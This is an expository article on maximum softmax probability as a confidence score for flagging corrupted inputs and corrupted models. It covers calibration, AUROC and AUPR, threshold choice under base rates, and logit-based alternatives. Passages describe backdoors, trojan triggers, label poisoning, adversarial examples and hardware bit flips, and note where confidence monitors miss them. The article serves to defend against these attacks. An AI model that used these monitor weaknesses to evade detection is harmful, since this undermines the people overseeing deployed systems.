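# Maximum softmax probability as a confidence score for detecting corrupted inputs and corrupted models

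## What a classifier's confidence measures and what can be corrupted

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. Most modern classifiers also produce a probability for every class. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these, the probability of the predicted class, and engineers commonly treat it as the model's confidence. It is convenient because anyone who can see the output probabilities can read it off directly. Defenders treat a low MSP on one input as a sign that the input is abnormal or that the classifier has misclassified it. They treat a low average MSP over ordinary data as a sign that someone has poisoned or tampered with the model, or that faulty hardware has damaged it.

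### From logits to a probability

A neural network classifier first computes one raw score for each class, called a logit. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, class k receives the probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. The class with the largest logit is the predicted class, and its probability is the MSP.

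If three classes have logits 4, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3. The first class therefore gets a probability of 54.6 / 58.3, or about 0.94, and the other two share the remaining 0.06.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 104, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, because the common factor cancels. MSP therefore measures how far the top class's logit is above the others, not whether the input resembles any of the classes in an absolute sense. The classifier also has no "none of these" option, so if it is given a chest X-ray, the pet classifier still divides all the probability among cat, dog and toad. With three classes, the MSP cannot fall below one third.

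Engineers can change the confidence without changing the prediction by dividing all the logits by a positive number, called the temperature, before softmax. A temperature of 2 turns the logits 4, 1 and 0 into 2, 0.5 and 0, and the MSP drops from 0.94 to about 0.74. The prediction stays the same because dividing every logit by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even, with each approaching 1/K as the temperature grows, and temperatures below 1 push the MSP towards 1.

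Changing the temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher MSP. Suppose one input has logits 1, 0 and −10, and another has 1.5, 0 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their MSPs are 0.73 and 0.69. At 0.5, they are 0.88 and 0.91, so the second input now has the higher MSP. This reversal cannot happen with only two classes.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence of 0.9 can be read as a claim that predictions like this one are right nine times in ten, which is true if the model is well calibrated. A more cautious reading is only that the prediction is more likely to be right than one made at 0.6, which is true if the model ranks its predictions well. A model can be good at either calibration or ranking and bad at the other.

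The usual definition of calibration comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, the predictions it makes with confidence p are right a share p of the time:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

Here Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, then, about 80 should be correct. No finite test set can check this at every value of p, so researchers sort predictions into M bins by confidence and compare the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

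$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where n is the number of predictions and B_m is the set that falls into bin m.

The choice of bins affects the ECE, sometimes a lot. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through nine predictions, six of them right. With five bins, the three most confident predictions (0.83, 0.85 and a wrong one at 0.92) share a bin, and the ECE is 0.104. With ten bins, the wrong prediction is alone in the top bin, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.92, and the ECE rises to about 0.18. Real test sets are much larger, but an ECE is still hard to interpret without knowing how the predictions were binned.

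Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were mostly overconfident. A 110-layer image network, tested on small photographs in 100 classes, had an ECE of 16.53%. They adjusted its confidence with a single temperature, which they chose to maximize the probability of the true labels in held-out data. This lowered the ECE to 1.26% without changing any predictions.

Some newer models are underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested ConvNeXt, a recent image classifier, on the standard ImageNet photographs. The model was right 86.2% of the time, but its confidence was lower than its accuracy, and its ECE was 0.094. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016. But for another recent model, EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.034 on images at the most severe level of distortion. So a temperature that suits ordinary images may not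 suit degraded ones, which are the images likely to matter for monitoring.

Calibration is also a property of groups of predictions, as Brom (2026) stresses in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*. Brom tested models that choose among options written in plain language. One of them, Jev 1.13, gave 819 answers in Portuguese with a confidence of 0.97 or more, and 6 were wrong. That is a good record for the group, but it doesn't show which six answers were wrong. Calibration can also be good overall but poor for a subgroup. After temperature scaling, a version of the open-weight model Laya had an ECE of 0.045 over all its Portuguese requests but 0.312 on requests about dates and times, though small groups inflate the measure somewhat.

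AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the standard measure of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The curve plots the share of right answers that clear a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers that do, for every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can compare confidence signals on different scales, which is why *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it instead of calibration measures. It can also measure how well a score separates other pairs of groups, such as familiar and unfamiliar inputs, or clean and poisoned models.

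An invented set of ten predictions shows how far ranking and calibration can come apart.

| Outcome | Confidence of each prediction |
|---|---|
| Right | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.93 |
| Wrong | 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.92, 0.91 |

The right answer scores higher in 23 of the 25 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 92%. Yet the average confidence is 0.947, while only half the answers are right. With ten equal-width bins, every prediction falls in the top bin, so the ECE is 0.447. A user who read the scores as probabilities of being right would expect about one error in twenty but get one in two. The scores would still help a user choose which answers to check, since checking those below a threshold of 0.955 would catch all five errors and include only one right answer.

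A classifier can also have an ECE of zero and a confidence that is useless for finding its mistakes. Pavlovic imagines a data set of seven cats, two dogs and a toad, and a classifier that always answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.7. Its ECE is zero because it is right 70% of the time, but its AUROC is 50% because all its scores tie.

Real models can also rank well but be poorly calibrated. In Brom's tests on English requests, a version of Laya fine-tuned by its developer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.884, but its ECE was 0.232 because it was badly underconfident. Setting the temperature to 0.40 lowered the ECE to 0.022.

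### Corrupted inputs

An input can cause errors even if no one has tampered with it. The most ordinary case is a misread input, which comes from the intended distribution but is misclassified, like a hastily written 7 that the classifier labels as a 1. Neither the input nor the model is corrupted, but a confidence-based monitor will react to misread inputs too.

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the training data, like the X-ray given to the pet classifier. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace the difficulty with such inputs to an assumption built into most classifiers, that test data will come from the same distribution as training data. They write that open-set recognition usually means detecting classes from the same data set that the experimenter left out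 of training, while anomaly detection allows for some abnormal examples in the training data. Researchers often use the names interchangeably.

An attacker can also alter a normal input slightly so that the model's prediction changes to one the attacker wants. The altered input is called an adversarially perturbed input, or adversarial example. The attacker doesn't need to be involved in training the model. The attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classifies this as evasion, an attack on a model already in use.

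With a triggered input, the attacker has prepared the model as well as the input. The input contains a pattern called a trigger, such as a small coloured patch in the corner of a photograph. The trigger activates behaviour hidden in the model during training, which is called a backdoor or trojan. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, although an attacker who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor.

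### Corrupted models

The simplest way to corrupt a model is to train it on wrong labels. *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense* (Li, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2024) describes two common versions: label flipping, in which the attacker swaps the labels of certain examples, and label shuffling, in which the attacker reassigns labels at random. In federated learning, an attacker can also corrupt the model more directly. Many participants train copies of the model on their own data and send the changes to a central server, which combines them, so a malicious participant can send the server arbitrary numbers.

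A backdoored model has learned both its proper task and a response to a trigger. Without the trigger, it behaves normally or nearly so. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes such trojans as dormant during normal testing. Poisoning the training data is the best-known way to plant a backdoor, but the programme also studied backdoors that attackers insert by editing the network's weights (its learned numbers) or changing its architecture.

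Weights can also change after training. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped bits in a graphics card's memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows, and a single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of image classifiers by 56% to 80%.

Hardware faults can cause similar corruption without an attacker. Engineers call it silent data corruption when a fault produces a wrong result without raising an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) lists latent defects in the silicon, ageing circuits and aggressive voltage or frequency settings among the causes. The resulting bit flips can alter a model's weights, or the intermediate values used to compute them, without stopping training. The damage does not always last. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports experiments that injected faults into different parts of language models during training. Faults in the query and key computations, which determine how much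 each word draws on the others, did more persistent damage. Faults in several other components caused larger jumps in the training loss that faded sooner.

These categories are hard to tell apart in practice. The programme that Reese and colleagues describe built 19,264 models for testing detectors, about half of them with trojans, and false alarms were a problem throughout. If a small patch changes a model's prediction, the patch may be a planted trigger or an adversarial example found for a clean model. If a model keeps getting one class wrong, it may have a trojan or just be badly trained. Some models acquire something like a backdoor by accident, for instance by learning to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut.

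### Two uses and their assumptions

To screen inputs, a defender flags every input whose MSP falls below a threshold. This assumes that familiar, correctly classified inputs tend to score higher than others. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found this tendency in image, text and speech tasks, but warned that softmax probabilities are misleading as direct measures of confidence. These findings are compatible because screening requires good ranking but not good calibration. The ranking must still hold for the inputs that matter, and an attacker who can shape an input has an incentive to pick one that scores high.

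To screen models, a defender averages the MSP over clean data, meaning inputs from the intended distribution that nobody has tampered with. This assumes that corruption makes a model less certain even on clean inputs. Li and colleagues make the strong claim that malicious attacks of any type push a model away from its previous state and so make its predictions more uncertain, though they compute their own confidence score from the model's loss on labelled examples, not from its MSP. The claim is easy to believe for shuffled labels but much less obvious for a backdoor, since the attacker wants the model to look normal until the trigger appears, and any drop in confidence on clean data would be a side effect.

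Calibration matters more for this second use. In a perfectly calibrated model, the average confidence over a data set equals the accuracy on it, and in any model the two differ by at most the ECE. A low average can therefore mean that accuracy has fallen, or that the model is underconfident for a reason unrelated to corruption. If ConvNeXt's confidence was below its accuracy in every bin, the figures from Hekler and colleagues imply an average confidence of about 77%. After temperature scaling, which changes neither the weights nor the predictions, the average must have been at least 84%. A defender who does not know the temperature, or who has no clean models trained in the same way for comparison, could easily mistake the 77% for a sign of damage.

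## Scoring a single input: the Hendrycks and Gimpel baseline

Screening an input by its MSP takes one run of the classifier and one comparison with a threshold. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it on neural networks for images, text and speech, using the same measures throughout. They called it a baseline because they hoped later methods would beat it.

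### The procedure

1. Run the trained classifier on clean data that it did not see in training, and record the MSP of each input.
2. Choose a threshold from those values. A defender who can accept false alarms on 5% of clean inputs picks the value that 5% of them fall below.
3. Run the classifier on each new input and take the MSP.
4. Accept the prediction if the MSP reaches the threshold. Otherwise flag the input for a person or another system to check.

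If 5% of clean inputs score below 0.62, for example, that score can be the threshold. The system then accepts the classifier's answer for a new input that scores 0.94 and sends one that scores 0.55 to a reviewer. The clean data must be separate from the training data because networks tend to be more confident on examples they have learned. A threshold based on training examples would usually be too high and would flag too many normal inputs.

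The method needs no retraining and no examples of abnormal inputs. The scoring step in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.softmax* is a single line that divides the logits by an optional temperature, applies softmax and negates the largest probability, so higher scores mean more suspicious inputs.

Rounding can spoil the ranking, however. When one logit is far above the rest, a computer may round its probability to exactly 1, so inputs that should have different scores tie. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found this even at the usual 32-bit precision. For a vision transformer, a common type of image network, the AUROC for finding errors on one set of small photographs rose from 86% with 32-bit numbers to 95% with 64-bit. They recommend converting the logits to 64 bits, or dividing them by a temperature,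 before softmax.

### Two tasks and how to measure them

Hendrycks and Gimpel test the score on two tasks. In error detection, every input comes from the intended distribution, and they use the score to separate the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. In out-of-distribution detection, they mix in inputs from another source and use the score to distinguish these from the familiar inputs.

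An input can be abnormal in error detection but normal in out-of-distribution detection, or the reverse. A misread 7 is abnormal only in error detection. A product review is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on film reviews, but the classifier may still judge correctly whether the reviewer was pleased. Jaeger and colleagues object to out-of-distribution detection because most researchers say they want to catch a classifier's mistakes, yet under the usual test, flagging a familiar input is a false alarm even if the classifier got it wrong.

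Accuracy is a poor measure for either task. The digit classifier in the paper misclassified 1.69% of its test images, so an error detector that never flagged anything would be right 98.3% of the time. Accuracy also depends on the chosen threshold. AUROC avoids both problems because it summarizes performance across all thresholds and doesn't depend on how common errors are.

Because that second property can also hide information a defender needs, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). When the goal is to detect errors, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are errors, and recall is the share of errors that are flagged. The curve plots precision against recall across all thresholds. A random detector has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of errors in the data, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

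Two of Hendrycks and Gimpel's out-of-distribution tests show how much the AUPR depends on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs. In one, they mixed photographs of scenes with the test images of a 100-class photo classifier, and 73% of the inputs were unfamiliar. In the other, they mixed news stories on two unfamiliar subjects with stories on six familiar ones, and only 4.5% were unfamiliar. The AUROCs were almost the same, 91% and 92%, but the AUPRs for finding the unfamiliar inputs were 96% and 56%.

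Researchers disagree about whether AUROC or AUPR is better when the cases to find are rare. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, which Hendrycks and Gimpel cite, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue that ROC curves can make a detector look more reliable than it is. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that rarity should not decide the choice. They prove that correcting any wrongly ordered pair of neighbouring inputs raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPR more if the pair is near the top of the ranking. AUPR therefore suits a defender who can check only the most suspicious inputs, and AUROC suits comparing detectors before choosing a threshold.

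A bad classifier can also score well on either measure. One that is always wrong gets a perfect AUPR for error detection, so Hendrycks and Gimpel tell researchers to report the classifier's accuracy too. Jaeger and colleagues prefer to average the error rate among accepted inputs over all thresholds, which combines accuracy and error detection in one measure.

### Finding misclassified inputs

The image experiments used the standard data sets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in 10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes). The digit classifier was a plain network with three layers of 256 neurons, and the photo classifiers were much deeper. The text experiments used small networks, some of them only linear classifiers on averaged word vectors. All figures are percentages.

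| Task | Classifier's error rate | AUROC | AUPR for errors | Mean MSP of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.7 | 97 | 48 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 5.0 | 93 | 43 | 80 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 20.7 | 87 | 62 | 66 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9 | 82 | 36 | 74 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3 | 89 | 42 | 53 |
| Reuters stories, 6 subjects | 2.5 | 89 | 35 | 77 |
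| Reuters stories, 40 subjects | 7.6 | 91 | 45 | 62 |
| Parts of speech in newswire | 3.7 | 96 | 51 | 71 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6 | 89 | 53 | 69 |

The score ranked correct answers above wrong ones far better than chance in every task. Among the image classifiers, AUROC fell as the error rate rose, but the text results did not follow this pattern neatly. The film-review classifier made fewer errors than the CIFAR-100 classifier, yet its errors were harder to detect.

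Hendrycks and Gimpel present the last column as evidence that MSP is misleading as a direct measure of confidence, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A high average confidence on wrong answers shows that some errors come with high confidence, which can happen even when a classifier is perfectly calibrated. For example, a perfectly calibrated classifier that gave every digit a confidence of 0.983 would also average 0.983 on its mistakes.

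Later benchmarks support using MSP for this task. Jaeger and colleagues found no published alternative that beat simple softmax scores across a realistic range of failures, and *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that no advanced score consistently beat MSP on medical images. The AUROCs from 2016 can't be assumed to hold in other settings, though. *TriScore* (2026) tests several image networks and reports AUROCs of 74% to 81% for a newer score at detecting misclassified images, and MSP does about as well.

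### Finding out-of-distribution inputs

For the second task, Hendrycks and Gimpel gave each classifier inputs from a different source. SUN contains photographs of scenes, Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets, and notMNIST contains printed characters in various typefaces. They also used images of random noise. The table shows some of their results, again in percentages.

| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP of unfamiliar inputs |
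|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91 | 56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88 | 77 |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 96 | 86 |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 85 | 92 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 99 | 83 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95 | 62 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 5 other subjects | 75 | 65 |
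| Newswire | Tweets | 80 | 81 |
| Newswire | Weblogs | 61 | 93 |

The score performed worst on text that resembled the training data. The newswire model labels each word with its part of speech, so the score was used to detect unfamiliar words one at a time. It did this moderately well for tweets but only a little better than chance for weblogs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel describe as unusually close to the training distribution. If the model labels most weblog words correctly, the missed detections matter little.

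Similarity to digits doesn't fully explain which inputs are hard to detect, since Gaussian noise looks nothing like a digit but was harder to detect than Omniglot characters. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) defines the ideal score as the probability density of the input under the unfamiliar distribution divided by its density under the familiar one. No other score catches more unfamiliar inputs at the same rate of false alarms. MSP does not estimate this ratio, since it depends only on the gaps between the logits.

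### Confident about noise, but more confident about digits

The MNIST classifier had an average MSP of 91% on Gaussian noise, images in which every pixel is a random number. Read literally, this is fairly high confidence that the noise is a digit. The average was lower, at 86%, on real digits that the classifier got wrong. Even so, MSP separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%.

These figures are compatible because the real digits usually scored even higher. Suppose most digits score above 0.98 and most noise images score between 0.85 and 0.97. A threshold of 0.98 then catches most of the noise. A threshold of 0.5, which might seem natural if the scores are read as probabilities, catches almost none. The defender needs the scores of clean digits to find a threshold that works.

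Softmax makes high values easy to reach because it exponentiates the logits. With ten classes, if nine logits are equal and the tenth is higher by *d*, the MSP is

$$\frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+9}$$

With ten classes, a top logit that exceeds each of the others by 4.5 gives a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 91%. Networks can produce gaps this large on unfamiliar inputs.

The average score of unfamiliar inputs is therefore a poor measure of how easy they are to detect. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers both had an average MSP of 77% on Gaussian noise, but their AUROCs were 97% and 88%. The AUROC was probably lower for CIFAR-100 because that classifier, which has the harder task, was also less confident on ordinary photographs, so its scores on photographs and noise were closer together.

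Plaut and colleagues found the same contrast in 14 language models tuned for chat. They asked each model multiple-choice questions and took the MSP where the model produced the letter of its answer. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, but their MSPs still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Average AUROCs ranged from 52% for Falcon 7B, the least accurate model, to 86% for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate. More accurate models tended to have higher AUROCs (a correlation of 0.83) but were not clearly better calibrated. The score worked less well on WinoGrande, a set of deliberately tricky questions about who or what a word refers to, where the average AUROC across models was only 58%.

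### Speech and a method that beat the baseline

Speech recognition fits the procedure less neatly because the model produces a sequence of sounds instead of one class. A transcription can be partly right, so Hendrycks and Gimpel tested only out-of-distribution detection on speech. They trained a recurrent network, which processes a recording step by step, on TIMIT, a collection of spoken English. This kind of network outputs a special blank symbol at most steps, with high confidence whether the recording is normal or not. So they left the blank symbol's logit out of the softmax when computing the score.

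Hendrycks and Gimpel then mixed the speech recordings with background noise from places such as airports, restaurants and trains. People could still hear the speakers clearly, but the network's transcription errors more than doubled. The AUROC for detecting the noisy recordings was between 98% and 100% for all eight kinds of noise, and it was 85% for detecting recordings of Chinese speech.

The score did worse with a different speech network that was more robust to noise, with an error rate of 29.7% on clean speech and 30.4% on noisy speech. The average AUROC across the noises and Chinese speech fell to 80%, and the AUROC for restaurant noise was 68%. MSP can reveal a distortion only if the distortion changes the classifier's output, and the noise changed this network's output little.

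To catch such inputs, Hendrycks and Gimpel added an "abnormality module". They first trained the classifier together with a decoder, a second network that reconstructs the input from the classifier's internal values. They then froze both networks and trained a small scorer to tell clean training examples from artificially distorted ones. For speech, the distorted examples contained synthetic white, pink or brown noise, while the test recordings contained realistic background noise. The module raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97%. In a similar experiment on digits, where the distorted examples were blurred, rotated and noisy images, it raised the average from 93% to 100%.

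The module beat MSP on some tasks but not all, and it requires extra training and a choice of distortions. Other researchers have since found scores that beat MSP on unfamiliar inputs, though *VOLTA* (2026) notes that many of them are worse than MSP at finding misclassified familiar inputs.

### How many flagged inputs are abnormal

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a working monitor uses only one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) therefore also reports the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of abnormal inputs. That rate alone doesn't determine what share of flags will be correct, which also depends on how common abnormal inputs are.

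Suppose 1% of inputs are abnormal, and a threshold catches 80% of them while raising false alarms on 5% of normal inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only about 14% of the flagged inputs (80 of 575) are abnormal, even though the detector is good. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, these detection and false-alarm rates would correspond to an AUROC of about 96%, as high as MSP achieved for Omniglot characters. The flags are still useful, since a reviewer who checks fewer than 6% of the inputs finds 80% of the abnormal ones, and only about 0.2% of the accepted inputs are abnormal.

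The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If π is the share of abnormal inputs, TPR the share of them that the threshold catches (the true-positive rate) and FPR the share of normal inputs that it flags (the false-positive rate), then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

The same detector has a precision of 94% if half of all inputs are abnormal, 64% if a tenth are, and under 2% if one in a thousand is. To make half the flags correct when 1% of inputs are abnormal, the defender would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.8% while still catching as many abnormal inputs.

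Axelsson (1999) described this problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His example was a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, of which about 20 come from intrusions. Even if a detector caught all the intrusion records, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would leave only about 2% of alarms correct. At one in 100,000, about two thirds would be correct. Axelsson worried that frequent false alarms would teach the person on duty to ignore every alarm.

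Test sets often hide the problem because they contain a far higher share of abnormal cases than real use does. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 or more for detectors tested on task runs by AI agents, 87% of which had failed. For one of these detectors, with the threshold set for 10% false alarms, the expected precision falls to 0.25 if 5% of runs fail and to 0.06 if 1% do. The formula can predict such drops well. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a detector's precision averaged 0.955 on two datasets made up mostly of true cases. On a third dataset, with only 10.5% true cases, the formula predicted a precision of 0.177 and the measured precision was 0.183.

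Of two detectors, the one with the larger ratio TPR/FPR has the higher precision at any given base rate, as *HALLMARK* (2026) points out for citation-checking tools. This is because the odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that any input is abnormal multiplied by that ratio. In the worked example, the ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 16 to 99.

### Choosing the threshold

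The simplest way to choose a threshold is to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that this needs only clean data. Balancing false alarms against missed detections also requires examples of abnormal inputs. Setting the threshold by false alarms is common in current research. For example, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) compares detectors for tabular data, including MSP, at thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate on familiar data.

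Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show how to attach a guarantee to this choice. Take *n* clean inputs that played no part in training. For a new input *x*, count the clean inputs whose score is as low as that of *x* or lower, and compute

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{count}}{n + 1}$$

A defender who flags every input with p(x) ≤ 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of flagging any given normal input. With 999 clean inputs, the defender flags *x* if at most 49 of them score as low as *x* or lower. The guarantee holds for any score, however poorly calibrated, but it assumes that normal inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as the clean sample.

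The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over the clean samples the defender might have drawn. The rate for any one sample varies around that average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points for samples of 99 clean inputs and 0.7 points for samples of 999. A defender who needs more certainty can choose a stricter threshold, and *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a method for finding one that keeps the false-alarm rate below a target with, say, 95% probability.

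Abnormal inputs hidden in the "clean" sample usually push the threshold too low. Suppose a defender wants a 5% false-alarm rate and sets the threshold to flag the lowest-scoring 50 of 1,000 supposedly clean inputs. If 20 of the inputs are abnormal and have the lowest scores, the threshold flags only 30 of the 980 normal inputs. The real false-alarm rate is then about 3%, and the monitor will miss abnormal inputs that a threshold with a true 5% rate would have caught. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds this pattern in practice, and reports that the error can go the other way if the abnormal inputs score higher than the normal ones.

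A fixed false-alarm rate ignores the cost of missing an abnormal input. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give a formula for the expected cost per input that includes both kinds of error:

$$\text{cost} = \pi\,(1-\mathrm{TPR})\,c_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}\,c_{\text{false alarm}}$$

The defender estimates this cost at several thresholds and picks the one where it is lowest. The table adds two thresholds, whose rates are invented, to the earlier example. Each false alarm counts as one unit of cost, and the totals are for 10,000 inputs.

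| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 50 | Cost if a miss costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (FPR 1%, TPR 55%) | 99 | 45 | 549 | 2,349 | 22,599 |
| Middle (FPR 5%, TPR 80%) | 495 | 20 | 695 | 1,495 | 10,495 |
| High (FPR 20%, TPR 93%) | 1,980 | 7 | 2,050 | 2,330 | 5,480 |

The low threshold is best if a miss is 10 times as harmful as a false alarm, the middle one if it is 50 times as harmful, and the high one if it is 500 times as harmful. Moving from the low threshold to the middle one catches 25 more abnormal inputs and adds 396 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss does more harm than about 16 false alarms. Moving from the middle threshold to the high one catches only 13 more and adds 1,485 false alarms, so a miss has to do more harm than about 114 false alarms. The defender must estimate the base rate as well as these harms,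 because if abnormal inputs were ten times rarer, both break-even points would be about ten times higher.

Reviewers' time may determine the threshold, whatever the formula recommends. If they can check only 200 of every 10,000 inputs, the threshold has to be near the score that 2% of all inputs fall below. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* likewise advises choosing the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle.

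For error detection, a well-calibrated model allows a shortcut. If the MSP is the probability that the answer is right, checking an answer is worthwhile when

$$\mathrm{MSP} < \frac{c_{\text{miss}}}{c_{\text{miss}} + c_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

If missing an error is nine times as bad as checking a correct answer, the MSP threshold is 0.9. This rule fails when the model is overconfident, and it does not apply to unfamiliar inputs because the MSP does not give a useful probability for them.

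Labelled examples can be used to choose a confidence threshold even when a model is poorly calibrated. Plaut and colleagues let overconfident language models decline to answer questions. They gave one point for a right answer, none for declining and minus two for a wrong answer, so a calibrated model should answer only when its confidence exceeds two thirds. They instead chose for each model the threshold that scored best on 20 labelled questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 60.0 to 65.2. Thresholds chosen from only 10 questions scored much lower, but still higher than answering every question.

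## Choosing between maximum probability and other scores

A defender can keep the threshold procedure and replace MSP with another score. The simplest alternatives use the raw logits, because softmax discards information that can help identify unfamiliar inputs.

### What softmax removes

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so MSP does not reflect their overall level, which can help identify unfamiliar images. According to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), unfamiliar images tend to activate the last hidden layer of an ordinary image network less strongly than familiar ones, and weaker activations usually produce a lower top logit.

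Two simple scores keep the level. The maximum logit, or MaxLogit, is the largest logit. Energy is the log of the summed exponentials:

$$\text{MaxLogit} = \max_k z_k \qquad\qquad \text{Energy} = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Both tend to be higher for familiar inputs, though some papers give energy the opposite sign. The log of MSP equals MaxLogit minus energy. So MSP and MaxLogit rank inputs differently only because of the summed exponentials, as Zhang and Xiang point out in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Entropy uses all the probabilities, and is higher when the model is less certain:

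$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The table scores three invented inputs to a classifier with three classes.

| Input | Logits | MSP | Entropy | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 9, 8 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 12 | 12.1 |
| B | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 4 | 4.1 |
| C | 12, 11.8, 2 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 12 | 12.6 |

A and B have identical probabilities, so MSP and entropy each give them the same score, but their maximum logits differ by 8. C could be a photograph of a dog that might belong to either of two similar breeds. If B is the unfamiliar input, MaxLogit and energy both flag it, while MSP flags C.

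The overall level of the logits is not always a reliable confidence signal. The training loss depends on the logits only through softmax, so ordinary training does not directly control their level. Zhang and Xiang split each logit into the length of the feature vector (the activations of the last hidden layer) and the angle between that vector and the class's weights. They trained a CIFAR-100 network with three different losses. The angle alone detected unfamiliar images with AUROCs of 79% to 82%, compared with 44% to 65% for the length alone. With focal loss, which gives hard training examples more weight, the length did worse than chance, and MSP had an AUROC of 82.1%, compared with 80.2% for MaxLogit.

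Entropy can separate inputs that have the same MSP. Suppose the top class has a probability of 0.5. If one other class has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 0.69, but if 50 other classes have 0.01 each, it is 2.65. *COOkeD* (2025), which combines the outputs of several image classifiers, reports that entropy was better than MSP at detecting images very different from the training data.

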